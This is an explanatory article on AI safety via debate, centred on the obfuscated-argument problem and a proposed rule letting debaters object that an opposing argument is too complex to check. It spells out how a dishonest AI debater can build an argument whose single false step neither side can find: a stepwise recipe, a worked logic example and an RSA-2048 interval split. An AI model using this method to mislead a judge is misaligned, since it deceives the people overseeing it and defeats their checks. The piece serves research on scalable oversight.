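# Letting honest debaters object that an opposing argument is too complex to check

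## How AI debate works and how a flaw can hide in a long argument

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who is either a human or a weaker model substituting for one, and the judge's verdict decides which debater is rewarded. The hope is that an honest debater will expose the flaws in its opponent's case. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can spread its argument over so many small steps that nobody, including its opponent, can find the false one. One proposed remedy is the complexity objection, in which a debater claims that an opposing argument cannot be checked. If the objection succeeds, the judge rules against that argument by default.

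### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

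Neither debater is assigned the false side, and the two may give the same answer. Developers would train a model by having it debate a copy of itself. If the training made true answers win, the model can then answer questions without debating. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question in any given setting.

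The full justification for an answer is usually a tree. The answer is at the top, supported by sub-claims, which are supported by further sub-claims, down to leaves that are small enough for the judge to check directly. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate covers only one path through it. The proponent, who puts forward the argument, splits the top claim into sub-claims. The objector picks one to attack, the proponent splits that one, and so on until they reach a leaf. The objector does not need to answer the whole argument, because one flaw is enough to defeat it.

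*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

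Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example, counting primes, in which every move is exact. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose the proponent says 173. The objector asks for the count below 512, which is actually 97. If the proponent says 97, it is committed to 76 primes in the upper half, where there are 75. If it gives any other number, its count for the lower half is wrong. The objector points to a half with a false count, and the proponent splits that half again. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, whereas a direct check would require going through all 1,024 numbers.

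One path through the tree is evidence about the branches nobody visited because the objector chose that path. An objector who wants to win and can go anywhere in the tree will go to the weakest place it can find, so if the proponent's claim holds up there, the rest is probably sound. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a single move can still learn which of two professionals is better by watching one game between them and counting the score, though the comparison depends on the players being strong.

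Debate rules should be both complete and sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines these properties for a newer protocol, but the definitions also apply to older ones. Completeness means that a debater with the true answer can win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that if the proponent's claim is wrong, an honest objector can beat it with overwhelming probability, whatever the proponent tries. Rules need both properties, because a judge could achieve soundness just by rejecting every argument, or completeness just by accepting every argument. The prime-counting game has both, as long as the debaters know how many primes lie in each range.

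### What the debaters have to know

That last condition is hard to meet. For numbers of up to n binary digits there are 2ⁿ candidates, and the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ steps for 200 digits. Without doing this computation, a debater cannot tell which half of the range contains the lie.

In their 2018 theory of debate, Irving and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose work grows only moderately with the length of the question. Without debaters, such a judge can settle only fairly easy questions or confirm answers that come with a short proof. They proved that with two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could work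 out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. They called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to achieve as much.

Their one experiment also did not test whether an honest debater can find a lie without knowing where it is. Two programs looked at a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right label while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the image. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when six pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and the dishonest debater had to commit to its false label in advance. Both debaters could see the whole image, so the honest one never had to search for the lie.

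In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, mostly about physics questions, in which people played all the parts. They found remedies for many of the tricks they encountered. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a term partway through, they designed a rule that lets the opponent question a copy of that debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since. They found no remedy for one trick, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Dishonest debaters could often do this. Other researchers had already pointed out that perfect play might be beyond any real debater. Barnes and Christiano added that human debaters, arguing in ordinary language, could frequently produce situations where it is.

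They called this the obfuscated argument problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the false step. The argument contains few false steps, perhaps only one, and is too large for a random search to find them. An honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false, which is true but gives the judge almost no useful information.

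Checking only one path through an argument works badly when the objector doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose each claim splits in two until the argument has 1,024 leaves, one of them false. An objector who knows which leaf is false can reach it in ten choices, but one who has to guess at each split will reach it, on average, in only one debate out of 1,024. In the other 1,023, the judge inspects a true leaf and finds nothing wrong with it, so the false answer wins. Debate is then no longer sound, even though the judge makes no mistakes.

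Running the debate a thousand times would help, but then the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and let somebody check it line by line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, shows that following a single path through the argument can save the debaters an enormous amount of work, but that this saving disappears if an objector must check every step. Barnes and Christiano used complexity theory to describe the resulting limit. If the debaters themselves run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where somebody can write down a complete proof short enough for a fast, randomised checker to verify. This falls far short of the original hope, which was PSPACE.

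A debater can be certain that an argument fails without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano explain that the debater's knowledge often comes from a different line of reasoning than the argument uses. An expert may recognise a wrong answer from long experience, or from a compact concept that a layperson lacks. The opposing argument avoids that concept and proceeds in small steps that a layperson can follow, so the expert can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is at fault.

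### Building an obfuscated argument

Nobody needs to understand the subject especially well to build one. Barnes and Christiano describe a general procedure, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Start with the answer to be defended, true or not.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim has enough content to support the answer once everyone assumes it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
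4. Argue that the sub-claim is true, and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

The flaw is hard to locate because the sub-claim in the second step is 50% likely to be true. If the answer is false, either the sub-claim is false or it is true but doesn't imply the answer. The objector would attack the implication if the sub-claim were 99% likely to be true, and the sub-claim itself if it were 1% likely, and would nearly always be right. At 50%, the objector has no reason to prefer one target over the other, and each further round of splitting doubles the number of places where the error might be. After enough rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to derive almost anything.

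In formal logic one can follow the error exactly, and Barnes and Christiano work through a case with four leaves. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater wants to establish. It picks a statement A that is true with probability one half as far as anyone can tell, and argues:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In logic, an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. F follows from (1) and (2), so the reasoning is valid. Since F is false, exactly one premise must be false. It is (1) if A is false and (2) if A is true.

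Next the debater defends each premise with the help of another coin-flip statement, B for the first and C for the second:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again the reasoning is valid, since (1.1) and (1.2) give A, while (2.1) and (2.2) give A ⇒ F. A judge who checks only whether conclusions follow from premises will find no fault. The fault is in one of the leaves, and which one depends on facts that neither debater has.

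| If A is | and | then the only false leaf is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | (1.1) |
| false | B is false | (1.2) |
| true | C is true | (2.1) |
| true | C is false | (2.2) |

The first row shows how this happens. A is false and B is true, so "B implies A" (1.1) is false. That makes the left side of (1.2) false. An implication with a false left side is always true, so (1.2) is true, as are both leaves under (2), which start from A. The other rows work the same way. If knowing whether A is true doesn't help predict B or C, each row has probability one quarter, so each leaf is 75% likely to be true.

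Another round gives eight leaves, each with a one-in-eight chance of being the false one. Ten rounds in total give 1,024 leaves, so any leaf the objector picks is 99.9% likely to be true. The dishonest debater needs only a supply of statements whose truth nobody knows, and these are easy to find. In the purely logical version, A could be a statement about a binary digit of pi that nobody has computed. Such a statement would seem strange to a judge in a dispute about icebergs, so the general procedure asks for sub-claims that an honest debater might have used.

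### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example that uses a real number, RSA-2048. It has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes, which its makers kept secret. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering such primes from their product. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher set a record by factoring a smaller number of the same kind, RSA-896, with the help of the company's model Claude (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). No factorisation of RSA-2048 is public, as Paganini (2026) confirmed at the end of November in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*. The example requires only that the two debaters cannot factor it. It would be rash to say that nobody can, because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have since announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the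 cryptography that protects the internet.

The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes. It runs a primality test, which reports that the number is composite. Such tests are fast and can identify a composite number without finding a factor. The debater then proves a lemma and shows that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a composite. The dishonest debater picks some number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all.

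Taken literally, this reply is flawed because the honest debater can always name a false half without knowing either secret prime. One of the two primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. If X is at or below the square root, the larger prime is above X, so the second claim is false. If X is above the square root, the smaller prime is below X, so the first claim is false.

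The dishonest debater can fix the argument by limiting it to the smaller prime factor. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater only needs to claim that there is no prime factor below X and none from X up to the square root. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side of X, the honest debater's test shows that the number is composite, and therefore that one of the claims is wrong, but the debater can't say which.

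The honest debater cannot reliably name the false half at every stage, because doing so would amount to factoring RSA-2048. If it could, the dishonest debater would cut the false half in two, the honest debater would point to the false quarter, and after about a thousand cuts a single number would remain, which would be a prime factor of RSA-2048. Winning this debate by the ordinary rules therefore requires the honest debater to factor the number, while the dishonest debater only has to choose X and assert two sentences, which takes no hard computation.

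Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a version with many intervals. The proponent splits the range from 1 up to the number into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The objector picks an interval, and the proponent splits it again. Both debaters can be confident that a factor exists, because they can run the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast check for primality. If the number is a product of two primes, at most two intervals in any one split contain a prime factor, so with a million intervals, at least 999,998 of the proponent's claims are true.

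Barnes and Christiano offered this argument as a simple illustration and did not think it would defeat a debate in practice. A judge could learn that factoring is hard and that the proof behind a primality test is much easier to check, and could treat the two sides accordingly. But their physics debates convinced them that less obvious cases exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate and calls the search for a modification that avoids them an active area of research.

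The problem matters beyond the theory because it could undermine a developer's case that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer might use debate training to make that case. The case depends on a debate along one path giving nearly the same answer as a judgement of the whole tree, which would take far too much work to carry out. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues name obfuscated arguments as the main way that could fail.

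## The objection that an argument cannot be checked

Obfuscated arguments work partly because the burden of proof falls on the debater who objects. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the rules they were using with human debaters at the end of 2019. Each debater backed its position with two to four short claims, then listed its objections to the other side's claims or to how they fitted together. The other side could concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round was about one of the challenged objections. If a debater could not show a flaw in an argument, the judge had to treat the argument as correct, so a debater who knew an argument was flawed but not where had no way to use that knowledge.

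Under the 2019 rules, an argument stands until somebody finds a false step in it. A successful complexity objection reverses this default and defeats the argument because nobody could find such a step.

### The rule as a move in the game

No published source appears to state this rule in full under one name. Several protocols contain parts of it, which together give roughly the following.

1. Either debater may object to an argument that the other has put forward.
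2. It must object as soon as the proponent has laid out its sub-claims, before anyone picks one of them to examine.
3. The objector does not have to name a false step. It has to show that a few errors, perhaps only one, would overturn the conclusion, and that neither debater could realistically find them.
4. The proponent may answer that the conclusion would survive a few errors, or that a competent opponent would have found the flaw if there were one.
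5. The judge decides whether the objection is justified. If it is, the argument fails by default, although nobody has shown any part of it to be false. If it isn't, the debate goes on as before.

In the argument with 1,024 leaves, an objector can point out that a single bad leaf would invalidate the conclusion and that neither side knows how to find it, instead of guessing its way down the tree. If the judge agrees, the objector wins without visiting any leaf.

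The proponent's second possible answer is that a competent opponent would have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano count an honest argument as indistinguishable from an obfuscated one only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge of this. If the debater can, the opponent's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that none exists. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater might be able to convince the judge.

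The timing in the second step guards against a tactic that debaters already use. *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, discusses a project in which AI critics saved their best criticism for the last turn, when nobody could answer it. The post recommends borrowing from American competitive debate, which bans new arguments in the final speeches and places the burden of proof on the side defending the proposition. It does not propose a complexity objection, but a last-minute complaint that an argument cannot be checked would be at least as hard to answer as a last-minute criticism of one step, so the same ban makes sense here.

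The rule must also specify whether a proponent whose argument fails can try another. If attempts are unlimited, a dishonest proponent can keep replacing one obfuscated argument with another. In a 2018 example from Irving and colleagues, where two debaters recommend holiday destinations, a debater who proposes Alaska and later switches to Hawaii has admitted defeat. Being this strict about complexity objections would penalize an honest debater who had a simpler argument available but chose the wrong one first.

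The closest full statement of the rule is in the protocol of Li and colleagues. One debater, Alice, always makes the arguments, and the other, Bob, always attacks them. After Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob can either pick one to pursue or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. If he shows this, she loses immediately, with no second attempt. So before she says anything, an honest Alice has to choose an argument that can withstand the objection.

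The same protocol can also reject an argument as too hard to check without either debater objecting. Before the debate, all parties agree on a procedure for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims. The procedure may reject a way of splitting a claim because it is too hard to verify, even if it is correct, and a debater who proposes a rejected split loses. Li and colleagues accept that some correct splits will be rejected, as long as the procedure accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

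### Why both debaters must have the right to object

Only Bob can object in that protocol. His opponent doesn't need to, because Bob never makes an argument of his own. In a debate where both sides argue for an answer, giving only one of them the right to object would require the judge to know in advance which one deserves it.

If both debaters can object that an argument is too complex to check, the dishonest one can use the objection against an honest argument. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater says that one of its opponent's two claims must be false, though it can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano point out that the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the implication in the honest proof. The two objections have the same wording, but only the honest debater's is true. Barnes made the point more generally in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), saying that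 each debater can claim to know that the other's argument has a flaw that would take too much computation to find.

Spot checks rarely distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are almost all steps of the obfuscated one.

A debater who is losing will also object whether or not it has grounds. Barnes and colleagues noticed this with ordinary objections under their own rules. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a more than 10% chance of succeeding. The complexity objection is especially tempting because the debater can make it without studying the argument. The rule therefore has to make the objector support the claim with something the judge can assess, perhaps through a further debate about the objection.

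### Other moves that resemble it

Debaters ordinarily win by naming a false step, which gives the judge something specific to look at. In the later rules that Barnes described to Filan, a debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses where the debate goes next. A debater who knows where the mistake is recovers those points by winning, while one who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. A debater who makes a complexity objection doesn't know where to look, so it cannot risk points on finding the mistake, and these deductions do not deter groundless objections.

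Irving and colleagues extend the notion of a false step to arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Debaters would state their confidence in each piece, and an opponent could attack a weak piece only if that confidence was overstated. This helps little against obfuscation, where each overstatement is tiny. If the dishonest debater calls every leaf certain and the honest one calls every leaf 99.9% likely, a judge looking at any single leaf has almost no reason to prefer either estimate.

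Asking for clarification deals with arguments that are vague rather than large. In one physics debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the question was what happens to the water level when an iceberg containing an air bubble melts. The dishonest debater said that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. The honest debater can ask an earlier copy of its opponent which meaning it intended, and either answer leaves a false step to attack. In an obfuscated argument, every sentence can be clear and the honest debater still won't know which one is false.

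Barnes and colleagues also considered a blunter rule that anyone who makes an ambiguous argument loses. They rejected it because an honest debater working within tight character limits will inevitably say ambiguous things too. A rule against complex arguments would have the same problem, since honest arguments about hard questions are often long.

### Admitting ignorance in the 2018 proposal

The earliest proposal similar to the complexity objection dealt with questions that are too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters would give misleading answers to such questions, and that nobody could tell these answers from true ones. They proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater also wins the argument that ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with any confidence. To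 refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that she could not counter. She could counter it by naming an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to weigh against it.

A more exact example is a board game. Two debaters disagree about who would win from a given position with perfect play, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice objects that the game would take too long to resolve within that limit. To test her claim, they play from the position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her defeat. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that a short debate could settle the question, and Alice's objection fails. If he doesn't, she has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate to cover.

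Alice cannot win just by pointing out that long games exist. In Go, professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves. These extremely long games don't affect who wins from an ordinary position, because a player who is ahead has no reason to enter them.

Two small game trees in the same paper make this precise. In each, two players called max and min take turns choosing a branch until they reach a number, which is the score. Max wants a high score and min wants a low one. The value of the game is the score when both play perfectly. The debaters argue about whether that value is at most 4, and they can play only two moves.

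In one tree, some branches are three moves deep, but the min player can always avoid them by steering towards a 4 or a 2. This proves within two moves that the value is at most 4. A debater who claims that the question is too deep to settle therefore loses, because the short debate contains the answer.

In the other tree the value is 5, so the claim is false, but it takes three moves to see this. Max chooses the deep branch. Min can follow, and the two moves run out before they reach a score, or it can choose the 10, which is even worse for it. So Max can prove that two moves are not enough. The plea of ignorance succeeds even though the question has a definite answer that one more move would have shown.

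Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if a debater can plead ignorance about any question and win. They add that developers could detect only some failures to strike the balance. Everyone would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance constantly. It would be harder to notice that Alice is claiming to know an answer when she should admit ignorance, and that her opponent can't win by pointing this out. An honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument is in nearly the same position.

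Like a debater who pleads ignorance, a debater who objects that an argument is too complex to check must still win the argument. But pleading ignorance means claiming that neither answer can be established, while a debater who raises the complexity objection may be certain of the answer and reject only the opponent's case for the opposite conclusion. In the RSA-2048 case, for example, the honest debater is certain that the number is composite.

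Playing out the debate doesn't test the objection either. In the board game, the dispute is about whether 100 moves are enough, and playing 100 moves settles it. A debate about an obfuscated argument does reach a leaf in the moves available, but the leaf is usually true, which makes the objection look unfounded. A judge needs some other kind of evidence to assess the objection.

### What the rule can and cannot buy

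In theory, a judge could easily protect itself from obfuscated arguments by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol designed to cope with obfuscated arguments, and Barnes commented on the post. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked her whether she had already known that such arguments should threaten only completeness. She replied that she had always seen it that way. Her 2020 post was about telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and did not claim that a judge couldn't get soundness "by just ignoring any arguments that are plausibly obfuscated".

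A false answer needs a flawed argument to support it. If an honest opponent can find the flaw, it points to the false step and wins. If it can't, it objects that the argument is too complex to check, and the judge throws the argument out. The false answer fails either way, as long as the judge upholds every justified objection. The judge must also not treat the failure of one side's argument as proof of the other side's answer. Otherwise a dishonest debater could win with a false answer by getting a true but complicated argument thrown out.

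Brown-Cohen and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way when they say that their protocol needs stable arguments "only for usefulness, not safety".

The rule does not by itself protect honest arguments that are long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano published partial trees of honest arguments about their physics problems to compare with the dishonest ones. Each tree had around 30 claims even though less than half of it was filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the leaves, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. A judge who rejected everything that looked like an obfuscated argument would have rejected these honest arguments too.

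Some debates may not have this problem. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about short stories that the judge had not read, and could show the judge verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem. But the debaters could usually settle a question with a handful of quotations, revealing 3.5% of the story on average, so these debates provide little evidence about questions that need a long chain of reasoning.

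Michael and colleagues had judges give probabilities instead of naming a winner, so that a confused judge could say so. They suggest that, as a last resort, judges could decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof. They acknowledge that this gives up some of the power of the 2018 proposal, in which an opponent's failure to refute an argument could count as evidence that it was true. That inference let a judge accept an enormous argument after a short debate. A judge who stops relying on it for large arguments is safer from deception, but has much less reason to hold a debate.

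The loss would be worse if dishonest debaters could cause it whenever they wanted. Barnes told Filan that she was as worried about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable. If the complexity objection succeeded too easily, a dishonest debater could force a draw against any honest opponent whose case was long enough.

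## What "too complex to check" can mean

How easily a complexity objection succeeds depends on what the objector has to show. "Too complex to check" could mean at least four things.

- The argument is too long, so the judge doesn't have time to read all of it.
- It is unfamiliar, in that its steps use concepts the judge lacks.
- It is fragile, in that it has many steps and one false step anywhere makes it fail.
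- It is inscrutable, in that the debaters themselves could not find a flaw if there was one.

Barnes and Christiano call arguments "inscrutable" when they are so long and unwieldy that a model might be unable to find an error in them. Length, unwieldiness and errors that a model can't find can each occur without the others, and a judge who upholds objections on the wrong ground will throw out good arguments and let bad ones stand.

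### Length

Debate is meant to let a judge rule on arguments too long to read, so length alone cannot justify the objection. A debate follows only one branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can also handle a derivation with no branches by halving it repeatedly, as in the prime-counting game, until one step is left.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a logic circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The proponent writes down the output of every gate, and the objector names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, its two inputs and its output. In a circuit of about a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits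 in all, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more bit.

This works only if the objector can tell which gate is wrong, and the paper assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption does little harm for an ordinary calculation, because the objector can run the calculation itself and compare the results gate by gate.

The same method can handle steps that need human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement for every study. The model writes down the verdict it predicts a person would give on each one. Its opponent disputes one verdict, and the judge checks only that study.

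The post also describes a case with no opposing debater. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, drafted laws for New York State and used a few key phrases to give himself enormous power. The laws were long, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not notice what those phrases did. An equally skilled lawyer working against Moses could have pointed them out.

The length of the debate itself may still cause trouble. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can keep only three consecutive statements in mind. In theory this is enough, but they suspect that people would judge less well this way.

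### Unfamiliar concepts

Irving and colleagues also consider a proof that is thousands of pages long and covers mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters have to continue until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check.

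That inference may still contain unfamiliar words. In the paper's example from category theory, both debaters accept that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. They also agree that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows and rule for Bob. Alice can't then reject one accepted statement after another, because she began by saying exactly where the first mistake was.

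Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. They say that only experiments can show whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. But unfamiliar words don't make an argument uncheckable as long as the judge can follow the rules for using them.

Often nobody can write down such rules. Barnes told Filan that a model may rely on a rule of thumb simply because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to say how well it worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent challenge either figure. But a reasonably efficient model won't have kept a record of how the rule did on each example, so neither debater knows the figures. The main problem is then that even the debaters can't check the claim.

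A judge who rejected arguments for using unfamiliar concepts would also tend to favour the dishonest debater. Obfuscated arguments avoid expert concepts, so the honest debater is more likely to need them.

### Fragility and random checks

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. Nobody knows which, so the judge checks 20 steps at random. The chance of finding the false one is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The judge would have to check 990 steps to have a 99% chance of finding it.

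Now suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 200 of the 1,000 steps are false. If the conclusion is wrong, each random check has at least a 20% chance of finding a false step. The chance that all 20 checks miss one is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the judge finds a false step at least about 99% of the time.

If a fraction *f* of the steps is false, *k* random checks find at least one false step with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For a given *f*, the length of the argument doesn't matter. If an argument has a million steps and 200,000 must be false for its conclusion to fail, 20 checks find a false step about 99% of the time when the conclusion does fail. If one false step is enough and only one is false, 20 checks find it about once in 50,000 attempts.

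In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove a formal counterpart of this result for computations that rely on many human judgements. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements is wrong. A judge can verify a robust computation with spot checks, without a second debater. In one of their protocols, the number of human judgements the judge needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of wrong judgements the computation can tolerate. They also cite other researchers' proof that no such method works for every computation. When a result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

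Spot checks also require the proponent to settle its answers before the judge chooses which ones to look at. Otherwise the proponent could adjust each answer to suit the question. In some protocols that Chen and colleagues describe, the proponent first sends checksums, which are short summaries computed from all its answers. These make later changes detectable.

Correct arguments can be fragile too. Suppose a judge is 99.9% confident in each of 1,000 necessary steps, and the possible errors are independent. The probability that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The judge should then think the argument more likely than not to contain an error, even if it is correct and the judge has found no error in any step.

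Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If three people judge each of the 1,000 steps, and each person errs independently 0.1% of the time, the probability that every majority verdict is right rises from 37% to 99.7%. This protects the judge against slips, but it doesn't make a false step easier to find. A group that checks only 20 of 1,000 lemmas will miss a single false one 98% of the time, however many people are in the group. The conclusion can survive a false lemma only if it is also supported by evidence that doesn't depend on that lemma.

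The figure of 37% also depends on the errors being independent. If the steps are either all true or all false, the argument is 99.9% likely to be right. If exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, each step is still 99.9% likely to be true, but the argument is certainly wrong. An obfuscated argument with about a thousand leaves is like this. So a judge who knows only that each step is 99.9% likely to be true can't tell whether the whole argument is almost certainly right, doubtful or certainly wrong.

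Barnes and Christiano changed their scoring rules so that an honest debater could at least express the difference. Under the new rules, a debater gives the probability of each claim assuming that the opponent's earlier claims are true. If one of two claims must be false, the honest debater can say that the first is 50% likely and that the second is 0% likely if the first is true. In the longer argument, it can say that the last leaf must be false if all the others are true, but a judge who looks only at that leaf cannot confirm this.

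Formal proofs can avoid this fragility. According to the PCP theorem, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites, anyone with a proof that a computer can check reasonably fast can rewrite it so that three randomly chosen bits are a meaningful test. A false proof rewritten this way has errors in so many places that a random check has a fair chance of hitting one. The theorem doesn't apply to arguments whose steps only human judgement can settle, which are the arguments for which debate is most useful.

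A judge can often recognise fragility from the structure of an argument. Li and colleagues compare two versions of the claim that most papers in a field support a conclusion. If two thirds of the papers support it, a few bad ones don't matter, but if only 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper reverses the majority. The judge can see this without knowing which papers are bad.

### What the debaters could find

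An argument can be inscrutable even if every step is correct, as long as the debaters could not have found an error if there had been one. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, always contains a flaw.

An argument is inscrutable only if neither debater could find a flaw in it, because an objector can sometimes use what the proponent knows. The debaters are normally copies of the same model, and Irving and colleagues suggest letting each one read the other's activations, the internal signals the model computes as it works. This would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. It wouldn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the proponent doesn't know where the flaw is either.

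An argument isn't inscrutable if the debaters can check its steps and it would fail only if many of them were false, because the objector can sample steps at random until it finds a false one. If a few false steps are enough to make the argument fail, whether it is inscrutable depends on whether the debaters have a better way to find them than guessing.

| Argument | Too long to read? | Unfamiliar? | Fragile? | Inscrutable? |
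|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of thousands of pages | yes | yes | yes | no, if the debaters know the field |
| Long calculation that a machine can check | yes | no | yes | no |
| Claim that a certain puzzle has no solution | no | no | no | yes |
| Proof that a primality test works | no | yes | yes | no |
| Search for factors, interval by interval | yes | no | yes | yes |

In the debate about the proof of thousands of pages, Alice doesn't need a complexity objection because she knows the field well enough to name the lemma she thinks is wrong, and the debate can proceed from there. If neither debater understood the proof, the same text would be inscrutable to them. More computing time can also make an inscrutable argument checkable without changing the argument.

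One wrong gate in the long calculation can change the final result, so a judge who rejected every fragile argument would reject this one. But any debater with a computer can find the wrong gate, and the judge can then confirm the error by reading a few bits. A judge who upheld the objection would be rejecting the kind of argument that debate handles well.

An argument can be short but still impossible to check. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the proof-of-work problem, which is to find an input whose hash has a required form, such as starting with a long run of zeros. The version in the post is so hard that a debater can't make up an example with a known solution. Suppose a proponent's whole case rests on the claim that a particular puzzle of this kind has no solution. The judge can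 understand this one-sentence claim. If the claim is false, there is a solution that the judge could confirm at once, but nobody can find it.

Here the objector knows which claim to doubt but can't show that it is false. If the judge asks the proponent for support, the proponent can divide the possible solutions into a million groups and assert that no group contains an actual solution. The argument is then also long and fragile, and its new steps are no easier to check than the original claim. A judge who looked only for length or fragility would miss the problem until the proponent had split up its claim.

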